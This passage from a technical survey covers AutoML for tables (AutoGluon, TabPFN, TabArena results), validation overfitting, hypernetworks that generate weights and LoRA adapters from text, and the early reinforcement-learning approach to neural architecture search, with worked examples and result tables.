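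AutoGluon's developers also compared it with people, using data from eleven prediction contests hosted on the website Kaggle. In the two contests where it did best, AutoGluon beat 99% of the participants after four hours of training on the raw data. In a contest with 3,000 teams, that would still leave about thirty ahead. The organisers had already chosen the question, assembled the table and fixed the measure of success, so the comparison covered only building a model for a given table, which is one part of a data scientist's job.

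### TabPFN

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, removed the search for each dataset almost entirely. They trained one neural network, TabPFN, that takes a whole table as input and predicts the missing answers:

1. A program generates an artificial table. It draws a random graph of causes and effects, computes each quantity from its causes with some noise, and picks some of the quantities as columns and one as the answer.
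2. The program hides some of the answers, and the network predicts them from the rest of the table.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, and the process repeats over about 100 million artificial tables.
4. A user gives the finished network a real table with both labelled and unlabelled rows. It returns predictions in a single pass, without changing its weights.

Training minimises the loss

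$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_{\theta}(y^{*} \mid x^{*}, D)\big]$$

where $D$ is the labelled rows, $x^{*}$ is a new row with answer $y^{*}$, and $q_{\theta}$ is the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer. The average runs over all the artificial tables.

Suppose each table has one input column, containing 0 or 1. In half of the tables the answer equals the input, in the other half it is the opposite, and noise flips 10% of the answers. If the network is given one labelled row with input 1 and answer 1, the probability that the table follows the "equal" rule is 90%. For another row with input 1, the probability of answer 1 is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Predicting 0.82 gives the lowest average loss, so training pushes the network towards predictions that weigh the evidence this way.

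TabPFN's outer loop trains a network that itself works as a learning procedure, so TabPFN carries over much more between tasks than auto-sklearn's list of configurations does. But people still wrote the generator of artificial tables, and TabPFN works well only on real tables that resemble them. It also keeps nothing from the tables that users give it.

The 2025 version was meant for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On classification tasks, Hollmann and colleagues report that it took 2.8 seconds to outperform an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuning for four hours. They also compared it with CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, using a score that is 1 for the best method on a dataset and 0 for the worst:

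| | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.752 | 0.822 |
| TabPFN | 0.939 | 0.952 |

Untuned TabPFN did better than tuned CatBoost. The scale exaggerates differences on datasets where all methods perform almost equally well, so the table is better evidence of how consistently TabPFN led than of how large its lead was.

### The state of tabular benchmarks

TabArena is a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson and colleagues selected 51 datasets from 1,053 and began with 16 types of model. They tested most of these with default settings, after tuning, and as an ensemble of tuned versions. Scores are Elo ratings, as in chess. A model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it 91% of the time, and a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points.

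In the first results, from 2025, CatBoost was the best single type of model with tuning alone. Three other types, two of them neural networks, overtook it once each became an ensemble of its own tuned versions. A simulated ensemble of all the models did better than every single type and better than AutoGluon. On the 33 datasets within its limits, TabPFN led the other models by a large margin, and a tuned ensemble of TabPFN models also beat AutoGluon.

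By late 2026, pre-trained networks of this kind, called tabular foundation models, had taken the top places on the leaderboard. The company Neuralk-AI reports in *Seldon TFM family* (2026) that on 16 November the view for single models had 109 entries, and the twelve highest all used default settings. The leader, LimiX-2-1016, had 1,998 points, which implies that it beats a default random forest more than 99% of the time. Neuralk-AI developed the fourth-place entry, whose margin of error overlaps with those of the top three.

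AutoML systems that combine many models do not appear in that view. In May 2026 Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, reported in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that a variant with extra computation at prediction time clearly outperformed AutoGluon's "extreme" setting. In September it reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the new standard model took a fifth of the time of a more recent AutoGluon version and led it by 130 points, which corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons.

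TabArena covers only tables whose rows can be split at random into training and test data. Several of its maintainers tested harder cases on 142 datasets in *Beyond IID* (2026). Some required predictions for a later period, and others for a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Foundation models were significantly better than all other methods on half of the datasets, and at least one matched the best conventional model on another 20%. Conventional models, especially tuned neural networks, still led on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Foundation models also seemed weaker at predicting a later period, mostly because those tables tended to be large.

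TabPFN-3.5 accepts a million rows and narrows these gaps, but Prior Labs acknowledges that tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still perform better on large, grouped and time-ordered data. Results in a particular field can also differ from the average, as the title of the 2026 study *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* indicates.

The benchmarks are not fully independent of the systems they rank, because TabArena's maintainers include developers of AutoGluon and TabPFN. The maintainers declare these ties and publish their code and results, so competitors can check the rankings.

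### Overfitting to the validation data

The more configurations a search tries, the more luck raises the best score. In the first section's example, ten configurations each had a true accuracy of 90%, and the best scored about 90.8% on average. With 200 such configurations, the best would score about 91.4% on average.

This may have reversed one comparison in Auto-WEKA's results. On a dataset of German loan applicants with only 700 training rows, SMAC reached a cross-validation error of 19.6%, against 22.4% for the random search. On test data, SMAC's choice had an error of 28.3%, against 27.3% for the random search's choice.

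Thornton and colleagues had anticipated the problem and withheld 30% of the training data from the search. Afterwards, they checked whether each new best configuration also did better on the withheld data. For SMAC on the loan data, the rank correlation between the search scores and the scores on the withheld data was only 0.20. On the six datasets with at least 10,000 training rows, it was between 0.69 and 1.00, so overfitting was mainly a problem for small datasets.

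Scoring each candidate on more data splits also helps. If 25 splits were independent, averaging over them would cut the spread in the example above from 0.5 to 0.1 points, and the best of 200 would score about 90.3%. Real splits share most of their rows, so the benefit is smaller. For tables with fewer than 500 training rows, *Beyond IID* used five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, each with a new division of the data. This consistently gave better test results than a single round with eight folds. Erickson and colleagues found that relying on one validation split made all models perform much worse and distorted their ranking.

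Ensembles reduce the dependence on a single model that may have scored well by chance, but the program also uses validation data to choose the ensemble's members. Erickson and colleagues noticed that the models with the largest weights in their ensemble did not always have the best test results, and suspected overfitting to the validation data.

### The cost of search

TabArena tries 200 random configurations of most models with eight-fold cross-validation, which means 1,600 training runs for each split of a dataset into training and test data. It repeats this for 9 or 30 splits, depending on the size of the dataset. All the experiments for the first version took about 15 years of computing time. Few users need such precision, but even one search of this size takes more than a thousand times as much computing time as training a model once.

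Foundation models replace most of this computing time with a single large training run at the start. Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN on eight graphics processors for two weeks, or 2,688 processor-hours. If each use saves four hours of tuning, and an hour on the tuning machine counts the same as an hour on a graphics processor, about 670 uses save as much time as the training took. This estimate leaves out the time spent on failed designs and earlier versions.

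Prediction can take longer, however, because the network has to process the labelled rows as well as the new ones, unless it can store the results from the labelled rows. Among the ten best TabArena entries in November 2026, the median time for 1,000 predictions ranged from under 0.1 seconds to more than 8 seconds. A bank that scores a million transactions a day would therefore need from under two minutes to more than two hours of computing time a day, depending on the model. Within days, a conventional model that takes hours to tune once may use less computing time in total than the slower models.

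## Hypernetworks: networks that output another network's weights

A hypernetwork outputs the weights of a second network, called the main network, which then does the task. TabPFN, by contrast, adapts to a new table while its own weights stay fixed. HyperNEAT evolves its CPPN, a precursor of the hypernetwork, but most later hypernetworks learn by gradient descent. Researchers have used them to compress networks, to supply weights for new architectures and, more recently, to adapt large language models.

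### Fast weights

In 1992, a year before his paper on the self-referential weight matrix, Schmidhuber proposed a system of two networks. A slow network receives a sequence of inputs and, at each step, outputs changes to the weights of a fast network. Gradient descent trains only the slow network. The fast weights act as short-term memory because a change at one step affects the fast network's output at later steps.

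With one output per fast weight, the slow network would need a million outputs to control a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Schmidhuber also described a cheaper version, in which the slow network outputs one number for each sending neuron and one for each receiving neuron. The change to a weight is the product of the two numbers at its ends, so 2,000 outputs are enough. With three senders and two receivers, the changes might be:

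| | Sender 1 (1) | Sender 2 (0) | Sender 3 (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver 1 (3) | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Receiver 2 (−1) | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Both rows are multiples of (1, 0, 2), so a single step can make only a limited kind of change. Such a table is a rank-one matrix. The LoRA adapters that hypernetworks now generate for language models are sums of a few such matrices.

In *Hypernetworks*, Ha, Dai and Le (2016) note that the early experiments were small and that Schmidhuber described the version with a recurrent main network mainly as a thought experiment. They named hypernetworks and applied them to the image and language networks of the time.

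### Passing the loss through generated weights

A hypernetwork $g$ with weights $\phi$ takes an input $z$ and outputs the main network's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta = g(z;\, \phi)$$

The main network processes a training example using the weights $\theta$, which gives a loss. Gradient descent then adjusts $\phi$ by the same rule that Fernando and colleagues used for their DPPN. The rule combines the gradient of the loss for each generated weight with the rate at which that weight changes with $\phi$.

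Unlike the DPPN, the hypernetworks of Ha and colleagues have a fixed layout, and their input is usually an embedding instead of coordinates. An embedding is a short list of numbers that gradient descent also adjusts.

The two-weight network from the first section shows the calculation. Suppose the hypernetwork multiplies the embedding (0.5, 1) by its single weight $\phi = 1$, which gives $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. The gradient was −8 for $a$ and −4 for $b$, so the gradient for $\phi$ is −8 × 0.5 − 4 × 1 = −8. A step with a learning rate of 0.05 raises $\phi$ to 1.4, which makes $a = 0.7$ and $b = 1.4$ and reduces the loss from 4 to 1.08.

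One number now controls two weights, and $b$ is always twice $a$ as long as the embedding stays the same. This constraint does no harm here because $a = 0.87$ and $b = 1.73$ fit the training example perfectly. In a larger network, such constraints save storage but can rule out the best weights.

### Static hypernetworks

A static hypernetwork generates one fixed set of weights. Ha and colleagues first tried this on MNIST's handwritten digits, with a small convolutional network whose second layer has 16 input channels, 16 output channels and a 7×7 patch of weights for each pair, or 12,544 weights in all. The hypernetwork generates them from an embedding of four numbers in two steps:

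1. For each input channel, a separate linear formula turns the embedding into four new numbers. Each of these takes four coefficients and a constant, so the 16 channels need 16 × 4 × 5 = 320 parameters.
2. A second linear formula, which all the channels share, turns each channel's four numbers into its 7 × 16 × 7 = 784 weights. Each weight again takes four coefficients and a constant, which makes 3,920 parameters.

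The formulas have 4,240 parameters in total, about a third of the number of weights they produce. The total is this small because the second formula is shared. A single formula from the embedding to all 12,544 weights would need 62,720 parameters, five times as many as the layer itself.

The network with generated weights classified 99.24% of the test digits correctly, against 99.28% for ordinary training, a difference of four images in 10,000.

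The harder test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. One hypernetwork generated the weights of 36 layers in a residual network, a deep image network with connections that skip layers. Each layer had one or more embeddings of 64 numbers.

| Network | Trained weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary training | 563,000 | 6.73% |
| Narrow, generated weights | 97,000 | 8.02% |
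| Wide, ordinary training | 2,236,000 | 5.66% |
| Wide, generated weights | 148,000 | 7.23% |

Ha and colleagues say accuracy falls because different layers need different kinds of filter, which a shared hypernetwork can only partly supply. Their comparison doesn't include an ordinary network of about 100,000 weights, so it doesn't show that generating weights is better than building a smaller network. Generating the weights also saves only storage. The wide network still does the arithmetic of 2.2 million weights, about four times as much as the ordinary narrow network, which makes fewer errors.

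The embeddings and the hypernetwork stay fixed after training, so an engineer can generate the weights once, delete the hypernetwork and run the main network like any other.

### Dynamic hypernetworks

A recurrent network normally uses the same weights at every time step. In a dynamic hypernetwork, a small recurrent network runs alongside the main one and generates new weights for it at each step, based on the current input and the main network's previous state.

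Generating whole weight matrices this way takes too much memory. A main network with 1,000 neurons has a million recurrent weights. If the small network outputs an embedding of four numbers and the generated matrix is a mixture of four stored matrices, the system has to store four million. Ha and colleagues therefore kept one matrix and let the hypernetwork scale its rows, which adds only 4,000 coefficients:

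$$h_t = f\big(s_t \odot W_h h_{t-1} + u_t \odot W_x x_t + c_t\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the main network's state at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input, and $f$ is a fixed function applied to each neuron. $W_h$ and $W_x$ are ordinary weight matrices. The small network's embeddings determine $s_t$, $u_t$ and $c_t$ at each step. The lists $s_t$ and $u_t$ each hold one scaling factor per neuron, $c_t$ holds one constant to add per neuron, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's total by its factor.

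If one row of $W_h$ is (0.5, −1) and the previous state is (2, 0.5), the neuron's recurrent input is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Scaling the row by 2 gives (1, −2) and raises the input to 1, while scaling it by 0 removes the previous state's effect on the neuron. The hypernetwork can therefore strengthen or weaken a neuron's recurrent input, but it can't change the relative sizes of the weights in its row.

Ha and colleagues applied this to the LSTM and called the result a HyperLSTM. They trained it to predict the next character of a text and measured its performance in bits per character, where lower is better. The number of weights in each model is in brackets.

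| Model | Penn Treebank | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.312 (4.25 million) | 1.470 (14.81 million) |
| Larger LSTM | 1.306 (6.57 million) | 1.461 (18.06 million) |
| LSTM with layer normalisation | 1.267 (4.26 million) | 1.402 (14.82 million) |
| HyperLSTM | 1.265 (4.91 million) | 1.391 (18.71 million) |
| HyperLSTM with layer normalisation | 1.250 (4.92 million) | 1.353 (18.78 million) |

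The HyperLSTM clearly beat plain LSTMs, including larger ones. Layer normalisation is a harder baseline because it also rescales each neuron's input at every step, using a fixed formula based on the average and spread of the inputs. The HyperLSTM alone barely beat this much simpler technique, but combining the two worked better than either, so the hypernetwork had learned something the formula doesn't provide. On Wikipedia, however, the combined model also had four million more weights than the normalised LSTM.

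The HyperLSTM had the best log-loss on pen strokes from handwriting, −1,162 against −1,135 for a two-layer LSTM with more weights. Adding layer normalisation worsened the HyperLSTM's result to −1,067. The largest experiment used Google's system for translating English into French. Replacing its LSTMs with HyperLSTMs raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 38.95 to 40.03. Eight LSTM models working together had reached 40.35. The translation comparison included no layer-normalised version, so layer normalisation might have achieved some of the gain with less computation.

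A HyperLSTM changes its main network's weights with every character it processes, but it learns the rule for changing them during training and doesn't update that rule afterward. After processing a million characters, it is no better at generating weights than it was when training ended.

Chauhan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning*, advise using an ordinary network whenever it can do the job. Standard methods for choosing random starting weights are designed for networks whose weights are set directly, so they don't guarantee a suitable range for weights that another network outputs. The output layer can also become enormous. With 100 hidden neurons and one output for each of a million weights, that layer has 100 million weights of its own, so practical designs reuse a formula across many weights or output only a scaling factor for each row.

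### Hypernetworks that take an architecture as input

A hypernetwork can also take a description of the main network's architecture as input. In 2017 Andrew Brock and colleagues used this in SMASH, a method for choosing an architecture without training every candidate. At each training step, SMASH draws a random architecture, the hypernetwork generates weights for it, and gradient descent adjusts the hypernetwork to lower the resulting loss. After this training, SMASH generates weights for many new architectures, ranks them by validation error and trains the best one from scratch.

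Networks with generated weights perform worse than trained ones, but their scores can still be used to rank architectures if better architectures tend to score higher. Brock and colleagues found that the scores correlated with accuracy after normal training, except when the hypernetwork was too small. The architectures they selected performed about as well as hand-designed networks of similar size. Other architecture search methods also rank candidates using little compute, for example by sharing one set of weights among all the candidates.

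SMASH encodes each architecture in a fixed format. Graph hypernetworks, which Chris Zhang, Mengye Ren and Raquel Urtasun introduced in 2018, represent it as a graph instead. Each node is an operation, such as a convolution, and each edge shows where its output goes. Every node starts with a list of numbers representing its operation type. The nodes repeatedly update their lists using those of their neighbours, and a decoder then turns each list into weights for that operation. Since the same update rule works on a graph of any size, the hypernetwork can handle architectures larger than those it trained on.

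Boris Knyazev and colleagues extended this in 2021 with GHN-2, which they trained on a collection of a million architectures. In less than a second, it generated all 24 million weights of ResNet-50, a standard image network that was not in the collection. With these weights and no further training, ResNet-50 classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing and well over 90% after ordinary training. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, some networks with generated weights had the right answer among their top five predictions nearly half the time.

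Generated weights can also serve as a starting point for ordinary training. Knyazev reported in 2022 that GHN-2's weights were too similar to one another for gradient descent to train them well, that simple corrections helped, and that the benefit was smaller for newer architectures unlike those in the training collection. GHN-3, from 2023, is a larger hypernetwork based on the transformer, the usual design for language models. Its weights sped up training on ImageNet for a range of networks. On other datasets, networks that started from these weights also learned faster and reached competitive accuracy.

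Further training changes only the main network. A graph hypernetwork doesn't learn from the networks it has initialized, and improving it requires running its original training again.

### Generating LoRA adapters

A language model has too many weights for a hypernetwork to output them all, so recent work generates LoRA adapters. LoRA, a 2021 method, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

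$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many, and the product $BA$ is a sum of eight rank-one matrices like the one Schmidhuber's slow network produced. Ordinary fine-tuning finds $A$ and $B$ by gradient descent, separately for each task, while a hypernetwork outputs them in one pass.

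In 2025, Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues introduced Text-to-LoRA, a hypernetwork that generates adapters from a short description of a task. For each matrix to be adapted, it takes an encoding of the description and codes for the matrix and its layer, and outputs that matrix's adapter. One version learned to reproduce existing adapters and matched their performance on nine tasks. Another learned from the adapted model's loss on hundreds of tasks and did clearly better than the first on tasks not used in training.

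Imitating existing weights is difficult partly because many sets of weights compute the same function, as Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*. Different LoRA factors can likewise produce the same update. In the smallest case, where each factor is a single number, 2 and 3 give an update of 6, and so do −2 and −3. A hypernetwork trained to match both pairs may output their average, 0 and 0, which leaves the model unchanged. Training on the task's loss avoids this problem because the loss depends only on the adapted model's output.

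*LatentSkill* (2026) compares Text-to-LoRA with fine-tuning on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands to complete chores, such as heating an object and putting it away. The agent has a page of written advice for each kind of chore. All the trained methods learned from the same attempts by another model. The table gives the percentage of chores completed in familiar and new rooms.

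| Method | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Advice in the prompt | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| Whole model fine-tuned, advice in the prompt | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Separate fine-tuned adapter for each page of advice | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| Adapter from Text-to-LoRA | 50.7 | 47.8 |

In familiar rooms, Text-to-LoRA completed only three fewer of the 140 chores than prompting did, but in new rooms it did barely better than no advice. This was a hard test because its training examples covered only eight pages of advice, whereas its designers had used hundreds of tasks. The hypernetwork stays fixed after training, so it can produce an adapter from a new task description but doesn't improve by doing so.

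### Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE

Two hypernetworks from 2026 turn a whole document into an adapter that lets a language model answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. Doc-to-LoRA, from Charakorn and colleagues, first runs the document through the unmodified language model. A second network condenses the resulting activations into a fixed number of vectors, and an output layer turns these into an adapter. For a long document, Doc-to-LoRA generates an adapter for each part and joins them into one of higher rank.

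Doc-to-LoRA learns by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. Both are the same language model, but the teacher has the document in its prompt and the student has only the adapter. For an answer of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token $t$. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two agree. If only two tokens are possible and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.3, the divergence is 0.79. Gradient descent lowers this by adjusting the hypernetwork, and the language model stays as it is.

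Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, use the language model itself as part of the hypernetwork:

1. The program adds 148 memory tokens to the end of the text and runs everything through the language model, which carries an extra adapter for this purpose.
2. It collects the activations at the memory tokens from every layer. There are enough of these numbers to fill the adapter.
3. A small transformer mixes the numbers across tokens and layers.
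4. The program cuts the result into pieces and uses them directly as the adapter's weights.

Liu and colleagues first trained SHINE on six billion tokens of text. The adapted model had to reproduce a passage using only the adapter, or complete it after the hypernetwork had received only the first 70 to 90%. They then trained SHINE on questions and answers, and tested it on short web passages with 15 questions each. The F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

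| Method | F1 | Preparation per passage | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 23.2 | 0 s | 11.0 s |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 33.0 | 29.3 s | 11.0 s |
| Adapter from SHINE | 55.6 | 0.3 s | 11.0 s |
| Passage in the prompt | 69.4 | 0 s | 14.2 s |

SHINE was about a hundred times as fast to prepare as fine-tuning and much more accurate, but the fine-tuning baseline was trained on only five generated conversations per passage. Stronger versions of fine-tuning came closer. One, trained on the passages and synthetic text from GPT-4.1, scored 59.4 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, against 63.6 for SHINE. It also had to store 200 passages in one set of weights, while SHINE made a separate adapter for each. With the passage in the prompt, the model scored 86.8.

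SHINE's accuracy also fell as the text got longer. When Liu and colleagues padded the SQuAD passages with irrelevant ones to about 2,000 tokens, SHINE's score dropped to 37.5, while the model with the text in its prompt stayed at 84.9. SHINE had been trained on inputs of at most 1,150 tokens. A version that processes long texts in pieces beat the model without the text but still scored well below the model with the text in its prompt.

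SHINE completed 59.3% of the ALFWorld chores in familiar rooms and 61.2% in new ones, more than the same model did with the advice in its prompt. *LatentSkill* uses the same architecture but first trains it on about 171,000 documents of written advice. It completed 74.3% and 69.4%, and the extra training material probably explains most of this gain.

### A comparison with the same training data

Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE used different base models and training data, so their published scores don't show which design is better. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained both on the same language model, with the same generated questions and adapter size, and compared them with their own hypernetwork, CLIK. The F1 scores are averages over six sets of questions. The next column uses passages with invented names and dates, so a model can't answer from what it already knows.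 Preparation times and memory are for 2,048-token texts.

| Method | F1 | Invented facts correct | Preparation | Memory per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 16.8 | 0.4% | – | – |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 13.6 | 43.2% | 0.28 s | 40.5 MiB |
| SHINE | 21.2 | 53.2% | 0.26 s | 40.5 MiB |
| CLIK | 30.0 | 72.5% | 0.43 s | 40.5 MiB |
| Text in the prompt, stored for reuse | 50.4 | 93.8% | 0.18 s | 288 MiB |

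Doc-to-LoRA's adapters clearly carry information, but its long answers bring its F1 score below that of the model without any text. If the reference answer is one word and the model gives it in a ten-word sentence, F1 is only 18%. The invented facts are therefore a better test of what an adapter contains.

The scores are also much lower than the published ones. SHINE fell from 63.6 to 35.2 on SQuAD. Doc-to-LoRA scored 29.6, whereas *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured 66.8 with Doc-to-LoRA's original weights. The original Doc-to-LoRA was trained partly on SQuAD, but that may not be the main cause of the gap, since adding SQuAD and two similar collections to CLIK's training data raised its SQuAD score only from 46.3 to 47.0. The base models and the style of the training answers also differed.

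Zhong and colleagues developed CLIK, which took 39,100 processor-hours to train, about three times as many as either rival. To test whether CLIK's size explained its lead, they enlarged SHINE to the same number of weights, and the enlarged version scored an average F1 of 25.3. A smaller CLIK with about half as many weights scored 23.7, still ahead of the standard SHINE.

All three hypernetworks had difficulty with texts that contradict common knowledge, such as a passage that places a famous landmark in the wrong city. With SHINE's adapter, the model followed the passage 39% of the time and gave the usual fact 43% of the time. With the passage in its prompt, it followed the passage 85% of the time.

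An adapter doesn't save much time per question either. A server can process a text once, store the intermediate results and start answering each further question within 3.7 milliseconds, against 3.5 with an adapter. The adapter's advantage is that it takes a seventh of the memory for a text of this length, though it takes more than the stored results for texts under about 290 tokens. Compressing the stored results to 36 MiB gave an F1 of 39.4, better than any adapter, but this method repeats the compression for each question, which takes 0.18 seconds.

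Training the hypernetwork takes far more compute than making any one adapter. In this comparison, training SHINE took 13,600 processor-hours. If each adapter saves the 29 seconds of fine-tuning that Liu and colleagues measured, SHINE must process about 1.7 million texts to save as much time as its training took. SHINE's weights stay fixed while it generates these adapters, so it doesn't get better at making them.

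### What generated adapters have in common

Yang and colleagues compared the adapters that hypernetworks generated for 500 passages with adapters fine-tuned on the same passages. For each method, they measured the average cosine similarity between adapters for different passages. Cosine similarity is 1 when two adapters change the model's weights in the same direction and 0 when the changes are unrelated. The average was between 0.001 and 0.025 for fine-tuned adapters, 0.144 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.888 for SHINE.

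If every SHINE adapter consists of a shared part and a part specific to its passage, a similarity of 0.888 means the specific part is only about 11% of the adapter's squared length. The shared part may carry general behaviour, such as how to answer a question without the text. Zhong and colleagues found a similar division in CLIK and tested a version that learns most of the adapter once for all texts. That version generates one-fourteenth as many numbers per text and still scored 26.4, compared with 30.0 for the full version.

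The shared part makes it hard to combine documents. Adding five SHINE adapters makes the shared part about five times as strong, far outside the range the model trained with, and the F1 score on SQuAD fell to zero. Yang and colleagues' method, Latent Merger, instead averages the hypernetwork's intermediate numbers before the last step and adds a correction from a small trained network. The hypernetwork then generates one adapter from the result, which the model has to use to answer questions about all the documents.

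| Documents in one adapter | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 66.8 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 21.0 | 30.2 |

Latent Merger did better than averaging the finished adapters, which scored 23.6 for ten documents with SHINE. But Liu and colleagues had measured 22.0 on SQuAD for the same language model with no passage, so most of the benefit had disappeared by ten documents. Latent Merger trains only the small merging network and keeps the hypernetwork frozen.

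Updating an adapter with new information is another unsolved problem. Zhong and colleagues used CLIK to generate a new adapter from its previous one and the latest question and answer. The average SQuAD score over five turns was 25.2, compared with 46.3 when they kept the first adapter. CLIK had never been trained with adapters as input, and they suggest that a hypernetwork would have to learn to update adapters separately.

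### Updating an agent from feedback

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vSFT*, avoid this problem by keeping the accumulated information as text. Their method, verbally supervised fine-tuning, changes an agent's weights after each failed attempt at a task:

1. The hypernetwork turns the agent's instructions and some worked examples into an adapter.
2. The agent attempts the task with this adapter and without those texts in its prompt.
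3. If the attempt fails, a supervisor writes a diagnosis and some general advice. The supervisor can be the same language model or a stronger one.
4. The program adds this feedback to a short list that keeps only the most recent entries.
5. The hypernetwork generates a new adapter from the instructions, the examples and the list. It replaces the old adapter, and the agent tries again, up to ten times in all.

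The hypernetwork starts from Doc-to-LoRA's trained weights. These gave a success rate near zero on their own, so Wen and colleagues trained the hypernetwork further on successful attempts by an agent that had the feedback in its prompt. In this training, the hypernetwork turns the feedback into an adapter, and the agent has to reproduce the successful actions using the adapter alone.

They tested a model with four billion weights on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Reflexion is an earlier method that puts the feedback in the prompt. GRPO and GiGPO are forms of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to whether attempts succeed.

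| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 78.8 | 30.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then Reflexion | 83.1 | – |
| GRPO | 84.0 | 44.2 |
| GiGPO | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| vSFT, first attempt only | 64.7 | 24.5 |
| vSFT, up to ten attempts | 92.7 | 49.0 |

Reflexion is the most direct comparison because it also had ten attempts and written feedback. But plain Reflexion wasn't trained on the tasks, so the fine-tuned version is the fairer baseline. vSFT beats that version by about ten points on ALFWorld. Having ten attempts also helps vSFT against reinforcement learning, though Wen and colleagues report that vSFT keeps its advantage when the reinforcement-learning agents get ten as well. The loop needs an environment that reports whether an attempt succeeded, and many real tasks lack this feedback, which both simulations provide.

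With a stronger model as supervisor, vSFT rose to 96.7% on ALFWorld and 59.8% on WebShop, so part of the improvement depends on which model writes the feedback. Wen and colleagues also merged the adapters from many tasks into one. On other tasks in the same simulation, an agent with the merged adapter did better than vSFT's first attempts, which suggests that some of what is learned from the feedback carries over.

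In this loop, the agent's weights change repeatedly in response to its own failures, which is closer to self-improvement than anything else hypernetworks have done. But the hypernetwork that turns feedback into weights learns only in advance, from data the researchers prepared. It does not change during the ten attempts or between tasks, so it gets no better at using feedback as the agent solves more tasks.

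## Neural architecture search, from 2016

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layers, operations and connections. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea back to the late 1980s, and NEAT later applied it to networks with a handful of neurons. It became a large field only after 2016, when two researchers at Google used it to design networks that could compete with the best hand-designed ones.

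### A controller that writes out an architecture

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network, the controller, to write out the layout of another. A few numbers describe a convolutional layer, such as the height and width of its filters (the patches of weights it applies across the image) and how many filters it has. A longer list describes a whole network, and a recurrent network can produce that list one entry at a time:

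1. The controller gives each possible filter height (1, 3, 5 or 7) a probability and draws one at random.
2. It takes that choice as its next input and draws the filter width, the number of filters, and the earlier layers that feed into this one. It repeats this for every layer.
3. The program builds the network and trains it for 50 epochs on 45,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.
4. It measures the network's accuracy on another 5,000 photographs. The cube of this accuracy is the reward.
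5. The program adjusts the controller's weights to make choices that earned a high reward more likely, and returns to step 1.

Cubing the accuracy widens the gaps between good networks. Accuracies of 90% and 92% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.78.

The controller's choices are discrete, so the program can't calculate how a small change in the controller's weights would alter a network's accuracy. It uses a policy gradient instead, a method from reinforcement learning that needs only the reward:

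$$\nabla_{\theta} J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\,\theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

$J$ is the controller's expected reward with weights $\theta$, $m$ is the number of networks in a batch, and $T$ is the number of choices that describe one network. $P$ is the probability the controller gave to choice $a_t$ after its earlier choices, $R_k$ is the reward of network $k$, and the baseline $b$ is a running average of earlier results.

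Suppose the controller gives 3×3 and 5×5 filters a probability of 50% each and picks 5×5. The resulting network's reward is 0.729, and the baseline, the average reward so far, is 0.75. If the update acts directly on the two scores that determine the probabilities, with a learning rate of 1, the probability of 5×5 falls to 49.5%. Without the baseline it would rise to 67%, because the reward is positive even for a network that did worse than average. Such errors would cancel out over many networks, but each network can take hours to train.

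The controller had two layers of 35 neurons. It learned which entries on a list tended to work well together on one dataset. Zoph and Le wrote the list, the training procedure for the candidate networks, the reward, and the rule that updates the controller. They also set the depth of the networks, starting at six layers and adding two after every 1,600 candidates.

### What the first search found

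The search on CIFAR-10 trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) later reported in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* that it took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. DenseNet, in the table below, was the strongest hand-designed competitor.

| Network | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, without pooling | 4.2 million | 5.50% |
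| Searched, with two pooling layers | 7.1 million | 4.47% |
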